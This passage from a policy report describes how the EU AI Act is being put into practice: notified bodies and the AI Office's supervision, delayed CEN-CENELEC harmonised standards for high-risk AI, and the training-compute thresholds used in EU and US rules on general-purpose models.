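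The Omnibus is also meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. Organisations that already certify medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in them if their existing designation shows that they meet some of the AI Act's conditions, including those on independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, they can make a single application for both designations. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products start to apply, by which time these organisations will need the full designation.

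A body's designation covers only certain types of AI. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for products, for the three kinds of biometric system and for the underlying technology. Image processing and generative AI have separate codes, and "agentic AI" falls under emerging technologies. Expertise in lifts alone therefore does not qualify a body to certify a lift controlled by a language model.

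### The AI Office as supervisor

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two categories. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a recruitment tool that a model developer builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority supervises an identical tool that a start-up builds on the same model. The first category excludes, among others, AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police forces and banks.

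The Office is also responsible for assessing and testing these systems before sale, where they require a third-party assessment. However, under the final text, the Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly.

This will probably involve few systems. Recruitment tools and most other listed uses never need third-party assessment, and the first group excludes regulated products. The remaining systems are mainly biometric, such as a face-identification service that a developer builds on its own model without fully applying the standards.

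The Office has greater powers after a system is sold. It can order a company to provide access to the system and explain how it works, and it can inspect the company's premises and appoint outside experts. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can offer commitments that the Office may make binding. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Omnibus leaves some of the procedure to Commission implementing acts, including the company's access to the Office's file and the events that interrupt the five-year limitation period for penalties.

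### The dispute over self-assessment

The best argument for self-assessment at present is that there are too few outside assessors to replace it. Member states have been slow to set up their conformity assessment frameworks, and if every recruitment tool and exam-marking system needed a certificate, providers would wait a long time for one. The cost would hurt small companies most. Providers also know their own systems better than an outsider can after a few weeks with the documents. They are legally responsible for the declaration they sign, and an authority can demand the technical documentation and order the system off the market.

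Critics of self-assessment can reply that later checks depend on somebody noticing the harm. An employer who buys a bad CV screener may never learn about the good applicants it rejected, and the applicants seldom know why they failed. The people at risk are not the provider's customers, so the provider has less commercial reason to test for mistakes that affect them. This is a good reason to have an outsider check such uses, which the Act does not require.

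A notified body could reject a badly chosen measure or ask for results by age and sex before the software sorted any applications. This would solve only part of the problem, because the body too would have to judge the provider's figures without official limits to compare them with.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence of how well internal control works will be hard to collect, because providers keep their assessments on file and authorities will see only those they request. Regularly inspecting randomly chosen files would help, and would need far fewer assessors than certifying every system.

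For biometric systems, the Act drops the compulsory outside check once a provider can apply a complete set of standards. That makes sense if the standards contain demanding tests with clear limits. But if they mostly require the provider to choose and document suitable limits, the provider of a face-recognition system will have as much freedom as the seller of a CV screener.

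## European standards for testing high-risk AI systems, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission requested a full set of harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. In 2025 it replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2026. By then the standards bodies had finished only one standard, which covers how a company organises its work rather than how well its product performs. In December 2026 it was the only harmonised standard that providers of high-risk systems could rely on.

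The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It leaves out the duties of GPAI model providers. However, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that the standards must also suit high-risk systems that companies build on GPAI models.

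### How JTC 21 works

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The national bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere.

A working group of experts drafts the standard and tries to reach consensus on it. The draft then goes to "enquiry", a public consultation in which each national standards body collects comments in its own country and votes. A second ballot, the Formal Vote on the final text, normally follows. The finished standard goes to the Commission, which decides whether to publish its reference in the Official Journal.

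The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

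### Why the standards ran late

Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries in JTC 21 and calls it the biggest committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen. The committee's secretariat, in its presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), listed three problems: many of the experts had never drafted a standard before, the work is technically difficult, and consensus takes time.

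According to Smith, a more fundamental reason is that the Commission asked for standards in areas that have no state of the art. A standard usually records what competent engineers already do, but for some of the Act's requirements, the committee had to work out good practice as it wrote the standard.

Nor could it simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The Commission ruled that standard unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. If recruitment software rejects good older applicants, for example, the company may see the risk as a lawsuit, whereas the risk under the Act is that those applicants lose the chance of a job.

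Delays like this are common in EU product law. Smith's examples include a cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade.

### The decision to speed up drafting

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided to skip the Formal Vote on a standard if its enquiry went well.

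Smith reports heated arguments among the experts over working methods and participation. Under these measures, most experts see a draft only when it is nearly finished, and the national bodies lose their second ballot. The main objection is that this weakens the consensus that justifies leaving the work to a committee.

CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the EU-funded organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and that the enquiry is still open to everyone. This is a fair answer about the drafting group, since somebody has to produce a text before others can criticise it, but it is less convincing about skipping the Formal Vote. When the vote is skipped, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so a serious mistake found during the enquiry might still be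 published. The Commission's review therefore becomes more important, because it could still refuse to publish the reference or publish it with a restriction.

### The planned set

*AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards service, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Many of these documents, such as a published standard on the skills of AI ethicists, have little to do with compliance. The table shows the main documents that answer the Commission's request. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

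| Subject | Document | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
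| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened 4 August 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Even the more advanced drafts are well behind schedule. According to CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026), the cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025. It went more than eight months late. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows a delay of more than fifteen months for the logging draft.

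Work on accuracy, the subject closest to a pass mark, is among the furthest behind. Accuracy originally shared Part 2 of the "trustworthiness framework" with robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from May 2025, says the framework contains "high-level horizontal requirements", which are general requirements for every sector. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* invited specialists in both subjects to join the work. By July 2026 Part 2 was about transparency, and in August DIN opened a project for a new Part 4 on accuracy alone. Robustness, which the Commission also requested, does not appear in the current title of any of the four parts.

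The rules for listed uses will start to apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the postponed dates are fixed. The quality management standard took eleven and a half months to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity would arrive in spring 2027. To get there before the rules start, the accuracy draft would have to enter enquiry before the end of December 2026, and providers would still have no time to apply it beforehand.

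Missing standards affect providers of biometric systems most, because without a complete set these providers need a notified body to assess their systems. Makers of radio equipment had the same problem. Smith recalls that nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment of some cybersecurity requirements until a standard became available in 2025.

### EN 18286: how a provider organises its work

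EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the standard's reference.

Implementing the standard brings a narrow legal benefit. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that does so is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system.

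The presumption does not extend to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. The standard also deals with risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but a procedure for checking data quality does not prove that the data are good. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, mentions all four topics in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI.

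The seller of a CV screener could follow EN 18286 fully, using a written procedure to set limits before each test and having a manager approve them, and still choose a low limit. An inspector could at least find out who chose it and why.

### What a tester would have to do

The JRC's brief says that the other standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and that they should mainly ensure that the measures and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The provider would still choose them, but it would have to follow set criteria and document its evidence.

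The brief is similar on most other subjects. For robustness, the standard should specify the test conditions, while the provider defines a measure that suits the system's use. For data, the standard should give criteria for choosing quality measures. For cybersecurity, it should set security objectives and specify how to verify them through testing, including against AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The logging requirements are the closest to a fixed list, since every system can record the time, the software version and the user's actions.

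The new accuracy part seems to follow this approach. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the part's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector, with no mention of a minimum score.

Standards bodies are also preparing test methods for particular kinds of AI. The draft prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for computer vision. The international bodies ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, and ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. They are also developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, and ISO/IEC 42007, guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes. Their published series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. None of these international documents gives a presumption of conformity by itself, but a harmonised standard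 can refer to them.

The stadium camera that looks for banned spectators shows what such methods involve. The simplest measure is the share of decisions the system gets right. If 50 of the 40,000 people at a match are banned, a camera that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time and catches nobody. A tester who had to show that the measure suited the camera's purpose would have to reject this one. A better choice is recall:

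recall = banned people detected ÷ all banned people who pass the camera

If the accuracy standard follows the JRC's advice, the company would have to explain why recall is an appropriate measure, set a minimum recall before the test and justify that minimum. It would need test images that resemble conditions at a real entrance, including poor light, hats and crowds. It would then run the test by a documented method and report the results in enough detail to show where the system performs poorly, for instance on older visitors.

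Suppose the camera detects 40 of the 50 banned spectators, a recall of 80%, and stewards wrongly stop four other people. On a more sensitive setting, it detects 48, or 96%, but stewards wrongly stop 40. The standard can require the company to measure both kinds of error and defend its choice of setting. Specifying an acceptable setting in the standard would require deciding whether catching eight more banned spectators is worth stopping 36 more innocent ones.

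### Why pass marks are rare

One reason standards seldom contain minimum scores is that somebody has to weigh one person's interests against another's, as the camera example shows. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* made the same point in September 2025, saying that the standards bodies would face "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights as well as technical matters. Engineers on a private committee have good reason to avoid such choices, and many critics would object if they made them.

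The uses also differ too much for a common figure. A recall of 80% might be tolerable at a stadium, where stewards are also watching, but far too low for software that looks for tumours. Where there is no state of the art, the committee has no basis for a number. If it picked one anyway, it could exclude useful products or approve bad ones.

These arguments are strong against one score for all high-risk systems, but weaker against separate scores for narrow uses. Face recognition at an entrance is a well-defined task, and developers have measured its errors for decades. The JRC accepts that requirements for particular sectors or types of system can supplement the general ones. A standard for such a use could at least set a maximum rate of false alarms, or a maximum difference between age groups.

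Giving providers so much freedom is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own criteria for accepting standards. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A requirement to choose a "suitable" threshold could meet these criteria only if the standard defines in some detail what makes a threshold suitable. Otherwise two assessors could follow the standard and still reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

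### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss its deadline or their text does too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if it has not published a reference to a suitable standard and does not expect to publish one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as the standards.

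In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate. Guidance would help providers understand what the Commission expects, but it would not give them the presumption of conformity or let a biometric company avoid assessment by a notified body.

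The Commission has reasons not to adopt common specifications. It would face the same lack of an established state of the art with fewer engineers than JTC 21 has, and companies might stop contributing to standards they expected the Commission to replace. But elected governments and the Parliament can hold the Commission to account for a choice about acceptable error rates more easily than they can a private committee. If JTC 21 cannot agree on limits for biometric systems, common specifications would be a reasonable way to set them.

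### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It said that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025) summarises a broader complaint that many of the Act's obligations involve fundamental rights, and that leaving private bodies to spell them out raises doubts about participation and legitimacy.

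The Commission replied that writing standards takes technical expertise, much of it in industry, and that companies are the main users of standards. It also disputed the claim that industry dominates. In a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the EU pays it an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

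This evidence is hard to assess. "Independents" could include consultants to large technology companies, and a head count does not show who has the time to attend every meeting and write the text. Corporate Europe Observatory cannot easily prove its case either, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission says it does not have the information.

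The two sides also disagreed about the law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argued that this applies only once it has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

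Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

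The Commission already has one such means in its request for the AI standards, which obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could require them to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. Outsiders could then check whether the people choosing the criteria for a face-recognition test work for or advise companies that sell face recognition. The commercial objection would hardly apply, because this would reveal little about the drafts.

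## Training compute as the trigger for rules on AI models, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act itself sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations for general-purpose models, whereas the standards for high-risk systems may never contain a pass mark. The US government twice used a threshold ten times higher, first for a reporting requirement and then for an export licence requirement, but had dropped both requirements by late November 2026.

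### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. This gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

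Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. For example, 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about ten weeks.

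When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's limit. Entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the limit. DeepSeek published these numbers, but developers of closed models, whose parameters are secret, often publish neither the model's size nor the amount of training text.

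### How governments chose 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, probably the largest model on sale at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was aimed at future models. The order also directed the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

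EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023 and wanted it to cover existing models. The Commission said at the time that it captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Covering such models fitted the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

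In January 2025 BIS returned to 10^26 as the threshold for its control on AI models, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that training compute is "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". According to another law firm, in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the limit was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the day, so no existing model needed a licence.

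| Limit | Rule | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | The model probably counts as general-purpose | In use |
| 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities | In force |
| 10^26 | US executive order, October 2023 | The developer reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^26 | US export control, January 2025 | The exporter needs a licence | Repealed November 2026 |

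### The American licence for model weights

The export control, entry 4E091 on the US control list, covered "model weights", which are a model's trained parameters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the agency chose to control weights. Developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can work it out, but producing the weights takes an expensive training run. A thief who obtains the weights can copy them and immediately send them anywhere.

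Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights to any destination. BIS would normally have refused one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places would not have needed a licence if they stored the weights under specified security measures and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a Brazilian company could still have paid to use a model online even if it could not obtain the weights.

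The control also extended to models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export controls. Gibson Dunn thought few closed models anywhere would fall outside it, but doubted that foreign developers would all hear of the rule or accept American authority over them.

Three exemptions narrowed the control. The broadest covered published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. A developer could therefore post a model online for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same model privately to one customer in Brazil. BIS does not generally control published technology, and a licence requirement is of little use once anyone can download the file.

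According to Perkins Coie, BIS also exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the performance of the most advanced open-weight model. If someone published an open-weight model that would take at least 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the American limit would in effect at least double. A Chinese developer could have raised the limit by releasing such a model. The exemption would also have required someone to judge how good the best open model was and how few operations others would need to match it, a judgment that compute limits are supposed to avoid.

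The last exemption covered closed models that a company had made by training an open model further. A model lost the exemption if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a total that sources describe differently, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie refers to the "total training" operations, while National Law Review refers to the operations used to train the most advanced open model. On the second reading, the 25% limit applied once that model had used more than 10^26 operations. If it had used 4 × 10^26, a company could have added up to 10^26 operations of training to any open model without a licence.

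None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge of BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS announced plans for a partial repeal, sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026, and withdrew it in March.

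The rule of 19 November 2026 removed entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. According to Holland & Knight, it also removed the extension to models trained abroad. BIS therefore never found out whether exporters would count their operations honestly or how it would have compared open and closed models.

### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

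The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^25, so the company already knows that the model will cross the limit. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect providers to make this estimate before the main training run starts. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it learns of it.

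The EU's count includes the main training run and, according to the Act's recitals, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model). The American rule also counted training after the main run, but excluded the collection and preparation of data.

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption can send its arguments with the notification. Benchmark results are an obvious form of evidence, for example if they show that an inefficient training run produced a model far behind the leaders. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its status and the provider has the extra duties. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

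The guidelines also use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. The criterion is more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission derived the number from a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much compute.

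A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than most companies would use to train a model from scratch. Nearly all companies that adapt an existing model will therefore stay below this limit.

### Why regulators count compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper in defence of such limits, recommends using them to detect models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. On this view, crossing the limit should lead to notification and then tests of the model, and the results should help decide what precautions the developer has to take. The executive order of 2023 came closest to this, since it mainly required developers to provide information. The AI Act goes further by attaching duties to the presumption, though it lets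 the provider contest it. The export control went furthest, because compute alone could stop a company from sending a model to most of the world.

A compute limit can be applied before a model exists, and it also spares small developers. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about seven million hours on an H100 at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Universities and most start-ups never spend that much on one model.

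Large training runs are also hard to hide. To reach 10^25 operations in three months, a company needs about 3,200 H100s, and employees, chip suppliers and often a cloud provider will know about them. BIS tried to use this in its January 2025 rule, which warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model was a "red flag" and told them to ask whether the customer meant to export the model (reproduced in AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

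An official who can see the company's records can check the figure with a few multiplications and without arguing about prompts or tools. Checking it is much harder for outsiders. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute of the company's Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on such estimates could pursue companies that had not crossed the limit.

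### What the count misses

The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. By comparing capability with compute, they estimated that better methods increased efficiency about sixfold a year.

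At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later, below even the criterion for a general-purpose model. If the true rate is threefold a year, the figure is about 4 × 10^23, still 27 times below the limit for systemic risk. These are rough extrapolations, because methods that help in a very large run may help less in a small one. But at any plausible rate, 10^25 operations would produce a more capable model than they did in 2023.

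Defenders of compute limits can answer that the leading companies use the better methods too. If everyone becomes six times as efficient, the developer with the most compute is still likely to have the best model, and compute still shows roughly who is at the frontier.

Kaplan's disclosure makes this answer less convincing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's statement. In January 2025, the BIS control was supposed to apply to the next generation of models. If BIS had kept and enforced it, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of these later models without a licence.

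Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers now use it heavily after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster rise roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and of models that reason at length before answering. In figures ITHome takes from Kaplan, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index.

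The EU and American counts both include reinforcement learning, but it can add a lot of capability for few operations. Suppose a developer has a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B produce a trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on all of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it about six, so the total is 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which adds less than a tenth to the original count. Reinforcement learning also makes the final count harder to know in advance, because a developer may decide to do more of it months after pretraining, on seeing how well the first round worked.

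Companies may return to much larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 operations. The article attributed this partly to a chip shortage, and researchers at Epoch AI expected the next model to resume the trend. If pretraining grows again, compute will separate the largest developers from the rest more clearly, but other developers will still be able to use methods that need less compute.

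Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", causes a bigger gap in the count. A teacher with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, and training a student with 8 billion parameters on them takes another 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's limit because it leaves out the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher. A student is usually weaker than its teacher but may come close on the tasks the developer chose, which could include dangerous ones.

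Finally, a training count leaves out the computation used to run the model. The hypothetical model in the first section broke into twice as many programs when it had tools, better prompts and more attempts, even though its training compute was the same. A law on training cannot easily cover this computation, because the developer does not know how much its customers will use. Controls on chips and rented computing are better suited to covering it, because they limit the operations available for both training and use.

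### Whether the EU should move its limit

By June 2025 outside researchers had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, including between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast predates Kaplan's disclosure, which suggests that the second range may be too high. Epoch AI concluded from a separate projection that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising their limits. It also warned that its counts were probably too low for limits far behind the frontier, because developers often do not publicly document smaller models.

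Far fewer companies than models will be involved, since one developer may release several models a year. But for each model above the limit, the AI Office may have to read a notification, a set of risk assessments and possibly a rebuttal. If most of those models are well behind the frontier, the Office will spend much of its time on the wrong ones.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the limit in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The limit was still 10^25 in December 2026. The Commission could change it without a new law, through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. Companies plan training runs many months ahead, so they also benefit from a stable limit.

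The limit could move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would suit the Act's definition, which is also relative to the leading models. But a competitor's training run, which might be secret, could then put a developer above or below the limit.

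Raising the limit to 10^26 would be simpler and would remove many ordinary models from the AI Office's list. It would also end the presumption for most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that were among the best in the world when Anthropic released them. The Commission would then have to designate these models one by one, based on evidence of what they can do, which would require a measure of capability. Until it has one, keeping 10^25 as a first screen is safer. The Commission could reduce the burden by quickly accepting rebuttals from providers whose models are clearly behind. A limit below 10^25 would catch more of the small, efficient models, but would also bring many more notifications from companies whose models pose little risk.

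## Proposals to set the threshold by capability scores, 2025 and 2026

The AI Act already lets the Commission classify models by what they can do. Article 51(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, gives two grounds for classifying a GPAI model as having systemic risk. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Commission may judge by "indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets point (a).

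The Commission has not yet attached a benchmark score to point (a). Read literally, the Act requires providers to notify it of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computation its training took. But the Commission says it does not expect notifications for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations unless it has designated them, so compute is the only automatic trigger in practice.

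### Designation below the compute limit

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. The evaluations also cover how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. The Act presumes a large reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

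The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It does not appear to have used this power. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) mentions no designation and says the panel had only recently held its first meeting. *AI Act*, the Commission's overview of the law as of September 2026, mentions none either. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show any designation, but neither document mentions such a list.

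To designate a model for its capabilities, the Commission would have to show that the model matches the most capable models, but it has no official method for comparing them.

### A score from four benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts in October 2025 to help the Commission apply the rules for GPAI models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes combining several benchmark results into one score. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

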